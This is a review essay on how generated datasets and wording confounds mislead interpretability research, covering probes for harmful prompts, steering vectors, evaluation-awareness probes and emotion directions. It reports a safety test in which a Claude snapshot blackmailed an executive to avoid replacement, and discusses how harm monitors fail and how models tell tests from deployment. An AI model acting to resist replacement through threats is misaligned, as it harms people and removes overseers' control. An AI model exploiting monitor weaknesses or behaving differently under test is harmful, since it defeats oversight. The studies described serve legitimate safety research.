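The researchers needed checks that did not assume the human-written questions were correct. In limit testing, they gave GPT-4o-mini the definition of a behaviour and asked it to choose the answers that showed the behaviour most, and then those that showed it least. On a good set of questions, the rate of answers matching the behaviour should be 100 percent under the first instruction and 0 percent under the second. Questions that get the same answer or a refusal every time, which the researchers call brittle, cannot be used to measure a model's inclinations.

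Many of the questions that failed were confusing, mislabelled or so unethical that the model refused to answer. The new questions allowed a wider range of responses in most categories, but those about self-awareness did poorly. The answers meant to show a lack of self-awareness often included human claims, such as loving spicy food, and models would not choose them even when told to.

Limit testing distinguishes a model that won't show a behaviour from a question that can't detect it. However, the researchers revise or discard questions that fail, and discarding the ones that models refuse removes topics on which safety training has a strong effect. They suggest keeping such questions by adding an answer option that amounts to a refusal. The results also depend on the instructions, since automatic prompt optimisation widened the range by up to 35 points in some categories.

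Two further measures describe the diversity of a whole dataset. The normalized volume ratio compares the smallest box that contains all the embeddings with the space available to them, on a scale from 0 to 1. Embedding diversity entropy measures how evenly the embeddings vary across dimensions. If $\lambda_i$ are the eigenvalues of their covariance matrix, $d$ is the number of dimensions and $p_i = \lambda_i / \sum_j \lambda_j$, then

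$$\text{EDE} = -\frac{1}{\log d}\sum_{i=1}^{d} p_i \log p_i.$$

A value of 1 means equal variation in every dimension, and 0 means variation in only one. The researchers had used 15 alternative instructions to frame the new questions in different ways, such as in a historical setting or as a moral dilemma. But the volume ratio rose by only 2.9 percent on average, and the entropy fell by 1 percent. The researchers describe both measures as a first attempt and advise caution. As the poet experiment showed, embeddings can spread out without a clear increase in the number of ideas.

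This study measured the models' answers rather than their activations, and its models are old. An early Anthropic model from 2022 wrote the original questions and was probably weaker than the models that answered them, so the study is not an example of a stronger model writing prompts for a weaker one. A current generator would make fewer of the cruder mistakes, such as printing "PICK THIS" beside an answer. The differences in topic would still give the two sets different weights $w_t$ in a difference of means, but the researchers did not test how much the resulting directions would differ.

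### Choosing the traits for a map of personality

In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) studied activations in Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B to map the characters that a chat model can adopt and find where its default assistant character sits among them. They worked with Claude Sonnet 4 over several rounds to list 275 roles, from consultant to leviathan, and 240 traits, such as calm, flippant and methodical.

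They used the persona-vector pipeline of Chen and colleagues to find a direction for each trait, then took the principal components of all these directions as the main dimensions of a "trait space".

The stated filter included a trait only if at least ten of its system prompt pairs showed a difference of at least 50 in the judge's scores. No trait could meet this rule, because the pipeline produces only five system prompt pairs per trait. The researchers may have meant pairs of responses to the same question. With 240 questions, each trait had 1,200 such pairs, so requiring only ten would be very lenient.

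A rule like this can exclude traits that a model shows whatever its instructions, traits that it refuses to show, and traits that a judge can't recognise in a single answer, but here it excluded almost nothing. The analysis produced 240 components each for Qwen and Llama and 239 for Gemma, which suggests that the filter removed only one trait, from Gemma. Nearly all the selection therefore happened when the researchers made the list of traits with Claude.

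The filter for roles removed more. Lu and colleagues calculated one vector from responses that fully played a role and another from those that partly played it, and kept each vector only if it had at least ten responses. Between 377 and 463 of the 550 possible vectors remained, depending on the model. A role could lose only one of its vectors, so these numbers do not show how many roles lost both.

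Principal components depend on which traits the generator lists. If it proposed twenty near-synonyms for "flippant", the contrast between flippant and serious would account for more of the variance and might become the first component. On Qwen, the first trait component has words including "edgy", "irreverent" and "mercurial" at one end and "calm", "solemn" and "serious" at the other. This contrast could be an important division within the model, or it could partly reflect how many words of each kind were on the list.

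Lu and colleagues acknowledge that their set of characters is probably incomplete, but they take some reassurance from finding that a few dimensions explain most of the variation in their data. In trait space, four components explain 70 percent of the variance for Gemma and Qwen, and seven do so for Llama. But finding a simple structure among the listed traits reveals little about traits that nobody listed. Agreement between the studied models has a similar weakness. The models' first role components correlated above 0.92, but all three had received the same roles, prompts and questions.

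The study's main finding, the Assistant Axis, is better supported. The axis is the average activation of the default assistant minus the average of the role vectors. Steering towards the assistant end made the models less likely to comply with jailbreaks, prompts designed to get around safety training. The jailbreaks came from an outside dataset, so the axis evidently captures something beyond the researchers' list of roles. The opposite end is more likely to depend on that list, which included ghosts, oracles and other fantastical characters. When steered far from the assistant end, Llama and Gemma wrote mystical, theatrical prose. They might have written less of it if the list had contained more ordinary people.

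The study also included simulated conversations, for which Lu and colleagues varied the generator more, using three models to play the user. With each of them, the studied models drifted away from the assistant character in therapy-like and philosophical conversations but stayed close to it when helping with code or writing. The result is therefore unlikely to depend on how one model plays a user. However, a single model, Kimi K2, proposed the conversation topics from user profiles that the researchers wrote. Its choice of topics could still affect how much drift appeared in each kind of conversation.

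### Specifying the topics in advance

Researchers can reduce the generator's influence by deciding more of the content themselves. In the emotion studies, they paired every emotion with a fixed list of topics. Yu, Zhuang and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Model as Attributed Training Data Generator*, tested a version of this idea on data for training text classifiers. Simple prompts that named only the class produced datasets with marked regional bias. Prompts that also specified attributes such as length and style matched the performance of the simple prompts at 5 percent of their ChatGPT querying cost.

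The attributes need to be specific. Xu and colleagues prompted models to vary the topic, length, complexity and style of their texts, but each model's texts still resembled one another more than they resembled the other models' texts, even across topics. The experiment used Bemba and Aymara, which the models write poorly, and the researchers expect the effect to be minimal in languages such as English. Still, the result suggests that a general request for variety works less well than assigning each text a particular topic.

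*CoverSynth* (2026), which generates questions for testing document search, shows that more detailed control can broaden coverage. Its questions covered more combinations of attributes than the reference questions did on all five document collections, and were spread almost evenly across the intended types of user. But *CoverSynth* measured that spread with its own list of user types and left out questions that matched none of them, so a human-written question from an unlisted type of user could not count as extra coverage. Broader coverage also did not guarantee better questions, since *CoverSynth* scored higher than the human-written sets on only half of the quality measures.

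Whoever writes the attribute list therefore chooses the topics, and if a model writes it, the original problem returns. A researcher who writes the list must still decide how to weight the topics. Giving every topic the same number of examples makes all the $w_t$ equal, although the studied model's users may ask about some of those topics every day and others almost never. A later section discusses Checkervarty's test of whether a wider range of conversations makes a probe more accurate.

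## How can wording be mistaken for the concept under study?

A dataset can mislead if the generator words the two sides of a contrast differently, even when it covers the right topics in the right proportions. For example, the warm prompts might be short and the cold ones long. A small calculation shows how much of a direction can come from such a difference, and why testing on more text from the same generator doesn't reveal it.

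### A worked example

Let a text's activation be the sum of two parts:

$$a = c\,u + 3s\,w.$$

Here $c$ is 1 if the text shows the concept and 0 otherwise, and $s$ is 1 if the text has a certain style and 0 otherwise. The vectors $u$ and $w$ have length 1 and are at right angles, so the studied model represents concept and style completely separately. The factor of 3 means the style changes the activation three times as much as the concept does.

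Now suppose that 90 percent of the positive texts have the style, compared with 10 percent of the negative ones. The average positive activation is $u + 2.7w$ and the average negative activation is $0.3w$, so the difference of means is

$$d = u + 2.4w, \qquad \cos(d,u) = \frac{1}{\sqrt{1 + 2.4^2}} = \frac{1}{2.6} \approx 0.38.$$

The resulting direction mostly reflects style, even though the model represents the concept cleanly. More generally, if the style has strength $k$ and appears in a share $p$ of positive texts and $q$ of negative texts, the difference of means is $u + k(p-q)w$, so the two shares affect the result only through their difference.

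A researcher would usually test $d$ by scoring new texts along it. Each text scores $(c + 7.2s)/2.6$, which is 0 for a text with neither property, 0.38 for the concept alone, 2.77 for the style alone and 3.15 for both. A natural threshold is 1.58, halfway between the two class averages. The table shows the results on four test sets, each with equal numbers of positive and negative texts.

| Test texts | Positives with the style | Negatives with the style | AUROC | Accuracy at the fixed threshold |
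|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same generator | 90% | 10% | 0.99 | 90% |
| Style unrelated to the concept | 50% | 50% | 0.75 | 50% |
| Style reversed | 10% | 90% | 0.19 | 10% |
| No text has the style | 0% | 0% | 1.00 | 50% |

The direction appears to work very well on held-out text from the same generator, because that text has the same link between style and concept as the original text. When the link is reversed, most negative texts score higher than most positive ones, which shows that the direction tracks style more than the concept.

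The probe fails differently in the last row. The texts there don't vary in style, so the small part of $d$ that lies along $u$ is enough to rank every positive text above every negative one. But all the scores fall below the threshold, so the probe labels every text negative. A sharp drop in accuracy on a new dataset can therefore mean that the probe ranks texts by the wrong property, or just that the threshold is in the wrong place.

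A difference of means is especially vulnerable to confounding because it compares only averages. A trained classifier can also learn from the exceptions, which are the positive texts without the style and the negative texts with it. A support vector machine, which places its boundary in the widest gap between two classes, would recover $u$ exactly from this dataset. But if every positive text had the style and no negative text did, the direction it found would have a cosine of only 0.32 with $u$.

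*Faithful Latent Harm Monitors Work No Better Than the Models Own Behaviour* (2026) reports results consistent with this. With 100 training examples, a learned probe for harmful requests pointed in almost the same direction as the difference of means, with a cosine of about 0.94 or higher. With 2,000 examples, the cosine was 0.32 or lower, and in one of two settings the learned probe reached an AUROC of 0.806, compared with 0.741 for the difference of means. But the gain may not come from discarding style, since training can remove any kind of irrelevant variation.

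The cosine of 0.38 doesn't determine how well a direction will transfer. *Comparing Linear Probes with Mahalanobis Cosine Similarity* (2026) compares probes using a cosine weighted by how much the new data vary along each dimension. This weighted cosine explained more than 93 percent of the variance in AUROC on new tasks in every condition, while the ordinary cosine explained as little as 6 percent. In the example above, the weighted cosine between $d$ and $u$ is 1 when no text has the style and about −0.74 when the style is reversed, so the same direction can be harmless on one dataset and badly wrong on another.

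### Probes for harmful prompts

In *False Sense of Security*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) tested whether probes for harmful prompts respond to harm or to wording. The probes were support vector machines trained on last-layer activations at the last token of each prompt, taken from Gemma, Llama and Qwen models with 4 to 72 billion parameters. Each training set combined one public collection of harmful prompts with one of harmless prompts. On held-out prompts from the same two collections, the probes were more than 98 percent accurate for every model.

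If all the harmful prompts come from one collection and all the harmless ones from another, any feature that identifies the collection also predicts the label.

Accuracy fell sharply when the researchers tested the probes on other collections. They trained the probes on harmless prompts from Alpaca and harmful prompts from either BeaverTailsEval or ForbiddenQuestions, then tested them on the harmful requests in HarmBench and AdvBench. The probes flagged at most 43.4 percent of these requests. For Llama-3.1-70B, the probe trained with ForbiddenQuestions flagged 0.5 percent of HarmBench and 0.4 percent of AdvBench. Accuracy on the harmless prompts in Dolly stayed between 79 and 95 percent, but a probe that labelled everything harmless would have scored 100 percent there.

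Wang and colleagues also trained naive Bayes classifiers, which see only how often words and short runs of words (n-grams) occur in a prompt. These reached accuracies of 0.84 to 1.00 on the in-distribution test, mostly above 0.95. The collections evidently differ so much in wording that this test can't distinguish a probe for harm from a vocabulary detector. It doesn't follow that the probes used the same words as the n-gram classifiers, since two classifiers can be equally accurate for different reasons. (The next section covers stronger text-only baselines, including static word vectors.)

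#### Cleaned and paraphrased prompts

To separate harm from wording, the researchers had GPT-4o replace the harmful content of each prompt with something innocent while keeping its grammar and length. For example, "How to make a bomb" becomes "How to make a bread", which removes the concept (harm) but keeps the style.

The probes classified at least 98.6 percent of the original harmful prompts correctly, but only 8 to 37 percent of the cleaned ones. Cleaned prompts count as benign, so an accuracy of 8 percent means the probe still flagged 92 percent of them as harmful. The paper confusingly predicts that a probe that detected harm would do much worse on cleaned prompts, which would make sense only if they still counted as harmful. But the next experiment makes the labelling clear by counting "benign" as the correct answer.

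In that experiment, GPT-4o paraphrased the cleaned prompts, changing the instructional phrases and sentence structure but keeping the harmless content. Almost all the false alarms disappeared:

| Studied model | Source of the prompts | Cleaned prompts flagged as harmful | Paraphrased prompts flagged as harmful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-4B | AdvBench | 75.6% | 17.3% |
| Gemma-3-4B | HarmBench | 75.5% | 9.5% |
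| Llama-3.1-8B | AdvBench | 79.4% | 4.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | HarmBench | 79.0% | 2.0% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | AdvBench | 73.6% | 0.2% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | HarmBench | 63.5% | 0.0% |

Individual words also affected the probes, which wrongly flagged 40 to 80 percent of the harmless prompts in XSTest. These prompts use alarming words innocently, as in "How to kill a Python process".

The problem appeared across classifiers and layers. Logistic regression and a small neural network did about as badly on cleaned prompts as the support vector machine. Probes on the first, middle and last layers all did well in distribution and poorly on AdvBench. The first-layer result is especially informative, because accuracy in distribution was already 94 to 98 percent before the model had processed the prompt much.

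#### How far the evidence goes

There is some doubt about how well GPT-4o cleaned the prompts. The researchers asked it for replacements that sounded or looked like the original words, such as "book" for "bomb", so the cleaned prompts shared more than grammar with the originals. They also asked it to preserve the original meaning, which is hard to do while removing the harm. Some cleaned prompts may therefore have remained suspicious, and the researchers don't report having people check them. Others were probably just odd, such as one asking how to make "a bread", and a probe trained on ordinary harmless instructions might well misclassify them.

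The paraphrasing test has a more serious gap, because the researchers paraphrased only harmless prompts. A probe that never flagged a prompt that GPT-4o had thoroughly reworded would have scored 100 percent. The researchers also needed to paraphrase the original harmful prompts. If the probes had still flagged the paraphrases, they would have been detecting something about harm, whereas misses would have made a much stronger case that the probes follow wording.

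For the other collections, Wang and colleagues report accuracy at a fixed threshold but no AUROC, so the probes may have scored unfamiliar harmful prompts higher than harmless ones but still too low to be flagged. When asked directly whether prompts were harmful, the models classified 96.5 to 100 percent correctly in four of the collections. But the researchers didn't test the models this way on the cleaned prompts, so the result doesn't show that the models would have done better than the probes on them.

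Later studies that report both measures suggest that the ranking often transfers to new datasets better than the threshold does. In *When Benchmarks Lie*, Fomin (2026), who works for the security company Zenity, combined 18 datasets of malicious and benign prompts, trained probes on all but one, and tested them on the one left out. With Llama-3.1-8B, AUROC was 0.996 under ordinary cross-validation, where every dataset contributes to both training and testing, and 0.912 on held-out datasets. At a fixed threshold, the probe correctly classified 81.8 percent of prompts from held-out datasets overall, but only 43 percent of those from HarmBench. It performed much better than Wang and colleagues' probes, probably in part because it was trained on many more sources.

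Fomin also found direct evidence that activations carry information about a prompt's source. A classifier identified the dataset with 96.6 percent accuracy using features from a sparse autoencoder, a tool that splits activations into more interpretable parts. Between 28 and 44 percent of the features with the most influence on the probe were shortcuts, meaning that their predictive value depended on particular datasets being in the training data. Eleven datasets were entirely malicious or entirely benign, which makes such shortcuts easy to learn. But performance also fell substantially on the datasets that contained both kinds of prompt, so the single-class datasets don't fully explain the drop.

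Scores may also be on different scales in different datasets. *Latent Undertow* (2026) applied Fomin's procedure to 29 datasets. A small neural network averaged an AUROC of 0.844 within the held-out datasets, but the figure fell to 0.747 when the researchers pooled its scores across datasets. No single threshold can work well when a typical score for a harmless prompt in one dataset is typical for a harmful prompt in another.

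However, moving the threshold would not fix everything. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) finds that probes clearly beat predictions based on the words alone when prompts are designed to defeat keyword matching, but lose much of that advantage on an independent set of prompts. On that set, they flagged 29 to 42 percent of harmless prompts that sounded harmful. *Measuring the Wrong Thing* (2026) reports that strong enough changes in surface form can destroy the ranking.

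Wang and colleagues' claim that the probes mainly capture shallow patterns is therefore stronger than their evidence. The probes may contain some information about harm that a fixed threshold hides. But wording clearly has a large effect on their scores, and the near-perfect in-distribution results did not reveal this.

The study also leaves open how much of the problem is due to generators. Wang and colleagues list the collections they used but don't say whether people or models wrote the prompts. Human writers following a template could produce the same regularities, though a generator can do so on a larger scale, repeating one turn of phrase across thousands of examples before anyone notices.

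### Answer letters in steering vectors

Matching two sets of texts on their surface features doesn't always remove the influence of those features. Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024) found an example in *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*. They used multiple-choice questions, mostly from the model-written evaluations of Perez and colleagues, each with two options labelled (A) and (B). They took activations at the answer letter and computed a steering vector as the difference between the mean for options that showed the target behaviour and the mean for those that didn't.

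If (A) had always marked the behaviour, the vector would partly have been a direction for the letter A. The researchers therefore assigned the letters at random, so that each marked the behaviour about half the time. They also balanced "Yes" and "No" in the datasets that used those as options. In the worked example, balancing would set $p - q$ to zero and remove $w$ from the difference.

They then measured how the vector affected individual questions in two chat models, Llama-2-7B and Qwen-1.5-14B. For each question they calculated

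$$m = \text{logit}(y_+) - \text{logit}(y_-),$$

where a logit is the raw score a model gives to a possible next token, $y_+$ is the answer that shows the behaviour and $y_-$ is the other answer. They added the vector at seven strengths, from −1.5 to 1.5, and fitted a line to $m$. The slope, which they call steerability, should be positive for every question.

In several datasets, steering made the behaviour less likely on almost half the questions (a negative slope). The slope also depended on which letter marked the behaviour, despite the balancing. Questions about accepting correction were easier to steer when that letter was B, while those about a model's awareness of itself were easier when it was A. Steering towards "Yes" was generally easier than steering towards "No". These biases explained a large part of the variation between questions in some datasets but little in others.

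A vector that mainly made the model favour one letter would produce this kind of pattern, pushing the model towards the behaviour when that letter marked it and away from it otherwise. Balancing should have prevented this if the effects of letter and behaviour simply added together, as those of concept and style do in the worked example. The remaining bias suggests that letter and behaviour interact inside the model, so the effect of steering towards a behaviour depends on which letter marks it.

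The letters come from the question template rather than the generator's prose, so this is a format bias, but it may not be limited to one model. Across datasets, steerability in Llama and Qwen had a rank correlation of 0.77, which Tan and colleagues take as a sign that it depends mostly on the dataset. That is plausible, but both models read the same questions, so the cause could be the wording or that some behaviours are harder to steer. Testing the same behaviours with questions from a different writer would show which.

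Both studied models are now old, and the result may not hold for current ones. More recent work on probes still controls for answer letters. *Diagnosing Correctness Probes under Self-Judgement Confounding* (2026), which examines probes for whether an answer is correct, uses regression to remove the effects of the answer's letter, probability and length in tokens from the probe's scores. The difference under test stayed positive in all 16 estimates after adjustment for probability and length. This is encouraging for probes, but it doesn't address Tan and colleagues' finding, which concerns how a model responds to steering.

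### Prompt format in probes for evaluation awareness

Format is even harder to separate from the concept in research on evaluation awareness, a model's ability to tell a test from ordinary use, because test questions often have a recognizable format. A probe that separates benchmark prompts from real users' messages may be detecting the model's representation of being tested or just a multiple-choice layout.

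Nguyen, Hoang and colleagues (2025), in *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models*, trained probes on Llama-3.3-70B. They built their preferred probe from 203 questions that they and Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote, such as whether the model knew it was being evaluated. Each question had "Yes" and "No" as lettered options, and they balanced which letter went with which answer. They subtracted the activations for one answer from those for the other, then tested whether the probe could distinguish test prompts from deployment prompts in part of the Situational Awareness Dataset (SAD).

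The probe reached an AUROC of 0.816, compared with 0.584 for a classifier based on prompt length and 0.598 for one that counted special characters. The researchers conclude that the probe had learned meaningful features of evaluation awareness. But these baselines rule out only crude shortcuts, and the researchers found signs of a subtler one. Prompts that the probe classified as tests often contained more structured or formatted elements, and its mistakes included real users' messages that resembled benchmark maths problems.

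#### Exchanging the formats

Devbunova (2026), in *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?*, tested this shortcut by varying format and context separately. The benchmark-style test prompts came from three standard benchmarks, MMLU, ARC and GSM8K, and the casual deployment prompts were the opening messages of real ChatGPT conversations. DeepSeek-V3 rewrote users' messages as multiple-choice questions or structured word problems to produce deployment prompts in benchmark format. The casual test prompts were the first turns of dialogues from MuTual, a conversation benchmark.

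The studied model was Llama-3.1-8B, so a stronger model was writing text for a weaker one. Devbunova matched the lengths of the original benchmark and chat prompts and trained one probe on only those two groups, as earlier studies had done. Devbunova trained a second probe on all four groups, so that format no longer predicted the label. The table gives the share of prompts that each probe classified as tests at layer 24.

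| Training data | Test, benchmark format | Test, casual format | Deployment, casual format | Deployment, benchmark format |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two groups | 98.8% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 94.5% |
| All four groups | 98.5% | 100.0% | 0.0% | 7.2% |

The first probe's classifications matched the prompts' format almost perfectly, and results were nearly the same at other layers. When DeepSeek-V3 rewrote users' messages in an academic tone but kept them free-form, the probe classified almost none of them as tests, so formal language did not explain the result. A probe trained in the usual way therefore can't show that a model recognises evaluation itself and not just the format of a benchmark.

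The 94.5 percent may not all be mistakes. The label "deployment" is based on where a message came from, and after DeepSeek-V3 had turned the message into a question with four options, a human reader would probably take it for a test too. The casual test prompts are also doubtful examples, since the first line of a benchmark dialogue may contain no sign that anyone is being tested. Devbunova describes these prompts as a proxy.

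The rewriting model, DeepSeek-V3, also affected the result. It sometimes added answers to the questions it produced, which was unplanned and hid much of the effect. The first probe classified only 55 to 70 percent of the multiple-choice rewrites as tests before Devbunova removed the answers, and 94 to 95 percent afterward.

The second probe could have separated the benchmark-format prompts by DeepSeek-V3's wording rather than by context, as in the first row of the worked example. Devbunova tested the probe on held-out prompts from the same four sources used to train it. In benchmark format, all the deployment prompts were DeepSeek-V3's rewrites, while all the test prompts came from published benchmarks. Rewrites by another model, or benchmark questions that DeepSeek-V3 had also rewritten, would help to rule out wording as the explanation.

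#### The models' own answers

*Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (Nayan, Sampath Kumar et al., 2026) asked models to classify the same four groups of prompts. The best open model reached an AUROC of only 0.622. Gemma-2-9B fell from 0.676 on ordinary chat transcripts to 0.508 on these prompts, close to chance, and Llama-3.1-8B fell from 0.644 to 0.491. Both did well on test prompts in benchmark format but got almost all the deployment prompts in that format wrong.

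If Llama itself treats anything that looks like a benchmark as a test, Devbunova's first probe, which follows format, may accurately detect what the model uses to identify tests. It would be a mistake, though, to describe this as a deeper awareness of context.

Nayan and colleagues argue that the models' activations contain information about a prompt's source that is independent of its format. They trained a logistic-regression probe on SAD prompts and tested it on rewritten versions of held-out prompts. The rewrites cut the accuracy of Gemma-2-9B's own answers from 57.5 to 33.8 percent, but the probe's AUROC stayed at 0.98 or above. The activations therefore still contained some information about the prompts' source when the new wording made the model's answers less accurate.

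It is less certain whether that information concerns evaluation. The mildest rewrites were neutral paraphrases, and unlike Devbunova's design, none of these tests swapped benchmark and chat formats between the two classes, so a probe could pass by detecting differences in topic or task that the rewriting preserved. A small exploratory analysis of Gemma-3-1B with a sparse autoencoder pointed to formatting features rather than a clear feature for awareness.

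The researchers also steered Llama-3.1-8B at three layers along the difference between test and deployment prompts. This changed its behaviour on three tasks, and random vectors had no such effect. But because the model's answers depend so heavily on format, steering along a direction for benchmark format could have the same result.

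## Is the signal in the studied model, or already in the words?

Emotion stories raise the same doubt as benchmark questions, but about vocabulary instead of format. If a model's activations show that a character is desperate, the model may have worked out how the character feels, or the activations may only reflect the story's wording. Banning the emotion's name from Sofroniew and colleagues' stories removes the most obvious clue, but leaves the other words common in stories about desperate people.

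### What the original study found in Claude Sonnet 4.5

Sofroniew and colleagues found that directions computed from the stories also responded to emotional content in other text. Peiris (2026) writes in *Functional Emotions or Situational Contexts?* that the directions track whichever emotion is relevant at that point in the text, and respond the same way whether the situation is a fictional character's, the user's or Claude's own. When the researchers projected the "guilty" direction onto Claude's vocabulary, the top words were "guilt", "conscience", "guilty", "shame" and "blamed". These results show what a researcher can decode from the activations.

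The arrangement of the 171 directions relative to one another resembled human judgments of emotion. The first principal component explained about 27 percent of the variance and correlated at 0.81 with human ratings of valence (how pleasant an emotion is). The second explained about 14 percent and correlated at 0.66 with ratings of arousal (how intense it is). Both correlations use only the 45 emotions that also appear in Russell and Mehrabian's 1977 ratings.

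The researchers also steered Claude along the directions, which changed its choices between activities and its behaviour in safety tests. In one test, Claude learned from emails that a company was about to replace it and that an executive involved in the decision was having an affair. An earlier, unreleased snapshot of the model blackmailed the executive 22 percent of the time, according to the technology news site IT Brief New Zealand. *Do Large Language Models Have Emotions?* (Goldenberg and Gross, 2026) reports that steering towards "desperate" and away from "calm" raised the rate to 72 percent, and steering the other way reduced it to zero.

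Only the steering results show that the directions can affect what Claude does. The decoding and geometry results describe how activations vary from one text to another, and the texts themselves may already vary in the same way.

### A baseline made of word vectors

A static word vector is a list of numbers, often 300 of them, that represents a word wherever it occurs. The vector for "sharp" is the same in "a sharp pain" and "a sharp suit". An algorithm computes these vectors once, based on which words appear near each other in a large body of text, so words that appear in similar contexts get similar vectors. To represent a whole story, a researcher can average the vectors of its words, which ignores their order.

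If $e(w_i)$ is the vector of the $i$-th word in a story of $n$ words, the story's score along a direction $d$ is

$$s = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \frac{e(w_i)\cdot d}{\lVert d \rVert}.$$

Every word therefore has a fixed score for each emotion, and a story's score is the average of its words' scores. If two stories use the same words, the method can't distinguish one in which a character leaves her husband from one in which he leaves her.

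Barenholtz (2026), in *World Properties without World Models*, tested how well this works on emotion stories. Barenholtz followed the original procedure, including removing the principal components of neutral dialogues, but used averaged word vectors instead of activations. Sofroniew and colleagues had not released their stories, so Barenholtz used Ogunlana's replication corpus. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct had written it from the same prompt, with one story for each combination of 12 emotions and 100 topics. Of 1,300 generated texts, 493 were unusable, almost all because they named an emotion. That left 709 stories and 98 neutral dialogues.

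Barenholtz built one set of directions from the stories and tested it on 188 stories about 25 held-out topics. For a second set, which used no stories, Barenholtz took the vector for each emotion word and subtracted the average vector for the other eleven.

| Word vectors | Story directions: AUROC | Story directions: 12-way accuracy | Emotion-word directions: AUROC | Emotion-word directions: 12-way accuracy |
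|---|---|---|---|---|
| GloVe | 0.84 | 41.5% | 0.75 | 27.7% |
| Word2Vec | 0.87 | 48.4% | 0.78 | 33.0% |
| fastText | 0.88 | 51.1% | 0.80 | 31.4% |

The AUROC is an average over the twelve emotions, with each emotion's stories compared against the stories for the other eleven. Random guessing would give an accuracy of 8.3 percent, and always choosing the most common emotion would give 11.2 percent.

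The emotion words alone recovered about 75 to 80 percent of the story directions' advantage over chance in AUROC, and somewhat more than half of it in accuracy. So banning the word "desperate" does little to hide desperation from a method that uses the words that usually occur near "desperate". The original study's example of a desperate character is a man who faces arrest, who has lost his job and whose wife has left him. The story never uses the word "desperate", but it is full of words that usually occur near it.

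The result also holds for human-written text, not only for text that a model wrote under a ban. Barenholtz repeated the test on GoEmotions, a collection of Reddit comments that annotators labelled with 27 emotions. AUROC was 0.79 to 0.82, and fell by only about one point after Barenholtz removed every comment that contained an emotion word, a synonym or a related form.

#### What the baseline leaves open

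Barenholtz did not run a language model on the Qwen stories, and nobody can run the baseline on the original Claude stories. The test therefore shows that word associations are enough for good decoding under this protocol, but it does not rule out that Claude's activations would do much better on the same text.

The choice of generator could also matter. More than a third of the texts by Qwen, a small model, were unusable, whereas Hollowell found no use of the banned word in a sample of 300 stories by Claude. A weaker model may rely more on stock vocabulary, which would make the baseline's task easier. But discarding the texts that named an emotion made that task harder. It also left the dataset uneven, with 41 to 91 stories per emotion.

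For a different concept, pain, static vectors and language models can be compared on identical text. Tagliabue and colleagues (2026) had reported a "pain" direction in 25 open models, and Barenholtz applied static vectors to their sentences. An independent review had already tested simpler baselines based on surface features of the text, found an AUROC of at most 0.73, and concluded that the difference was not lexical. Static vectors reached 0.85 to 0.88, and the language models 0.91 to 1.00. The language models' advantage was clearer when the comparison sentences described intense positive experiences. All 25 models separated pain from these, while static vectors reached only 0.66 to 0.71. The models therefore contained information about pain that averaged word vectors missed, although most of the main reported separation did not require it.

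The test can't cover steering, because word vectors don't produce behaviour to change. Barenholtz also excludes the original study's graded scenarios, in which one quantity changes while the wording stays almost the same. Averaged word vectors would barely differ between these scenarios, so they are probably better evidence of what Claude represents than thousands of stories with different vocabulary.

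### The replication in a base model

Hollowell's September 2026 replication in base Gemma fills part of the gap, because it used stories that Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote following the original design. Hollowell kept every setting that the original study disclosed and read layer 31 of 46, about two-thirds of the way through the model.

Gemma's geometry was very similar to Claude's. Its first component explained 26.7 percent of the variance and correlated with valence at 0.72. The second explained 13.4 percent and correlated with arousal at 0.67. None of 5,000 random reshufflings of the emotion labels produced correlations as high. The original values for Claude fall within Gemma's 95 percent confidence intervals, but these are wide (0.54 to 0.85 for valence) because there are only 45 emotions, so the comparison could miss a moderate difference between the models.

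Directions for related emotions were close together, with a cosine similarity of 0.987 between "afraid" and "scared". Hollowell sorted the 171 emotions into ten groups. The joy, anger and fear groups matched groups in the original study well. The others matched less well, and about a third of the assignments changed when the clustering algorithm started from a different random seed.

Hollowell nevertheless declined to count arousal as replicated. Its correlation with the second component changed sign several times in the earlier layers and became stably positive only from layer 27. The correlation also depended on the number of emotions, and its median fell to 0.43 with random subsets of 27. This standard is stricter than many studies apply, which makes the valence result more convincing, because it was stable across both layers and numbers of emotions. Van der Ben and colleagues, in *Where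 Do Models Find Happiness?* (2026), used two story corpora and found that the strength of the arousal result depended on the corpus. The next section describes this experiment.

#### Gemma before its first layer

Hollowell then repeated the procedure without running the model. Gemma, like other language models, first looks up a fixed vector for each token, called its input embedding. Averaging these embeddings over the same stories that produced the layer-31 results gives a static baseline.

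| Measure | Input embeddings | Layer 31 |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation of first component with valence | 0.48 | 0.72 |
| Correlation of second component with arousal | 0.18 | 0.67 |
| Variance in first component | 23.1% | 26.7% |
| Cosine similarity of "afraid" and "scared" | 0.960 | 0.987 |
| Cosine similarity of "joyful" and "happy" | 0.916 | 0.977 |

The pattern of similarities among the 171 directions was also much the same in the embeddings as at layer 31, with a similarity of 0.88 between the two. Much of the geometry could therefore be obtained from the words of Claude's stories and Gemma's fixed vectors for them. This agrees with Barenholtz's result, although Barenholtz measured how well the emotions could be told apart, while Hollowell measured how the directions were arranged.

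The evidence doesn't quite support Hollowell's conclusion that "the network has to build arousal for itself". The 0.18 is a correlation with only one component, and even in Gemma's early layers arousal correlated better with the first or third. Earlier researchers had recovered human ratings of both arousal and valence from static word vectors by looking for them directly. Gemma's layers clearly make arousal more prominent, but the input embeddings may already have contained much of the information.

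Gemma learned its input embeddings in training, along with its other weights. The baseline therefore separates the information Gemma stores about individual words from what it computes from their context. To separate Gemma's contribution from what is already in the text, the baseline would need vectors from an unrelated source, such as GloVe.

#### The directions on ordinary text

To check whether the geometry was an artefact of Claude's stories, Hollowell applied the directions to 723 documents from public collections, chosen because they activated at least one direction very strongly. For each pair of emotions, Hollowell measured how strongly their scores correlated across tokens. These correlations matched the cosine similarities between the directions at 0.907.

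Part of that figure is mathematically necessary, so it is weaker confirmation than it sounds. Two directions that nearly coincide will give nearly the same score to any activation. If Gemma's activations varied equally in every dimension, the correlation between two directions' scores would equal their cosine similarity, whatever the documents were about. A high match therefore shows that the activations on these documents vary evenly enough to roughly preserve the cosine similarities, which is a weaker claim than that the directions track emotion in the documents.

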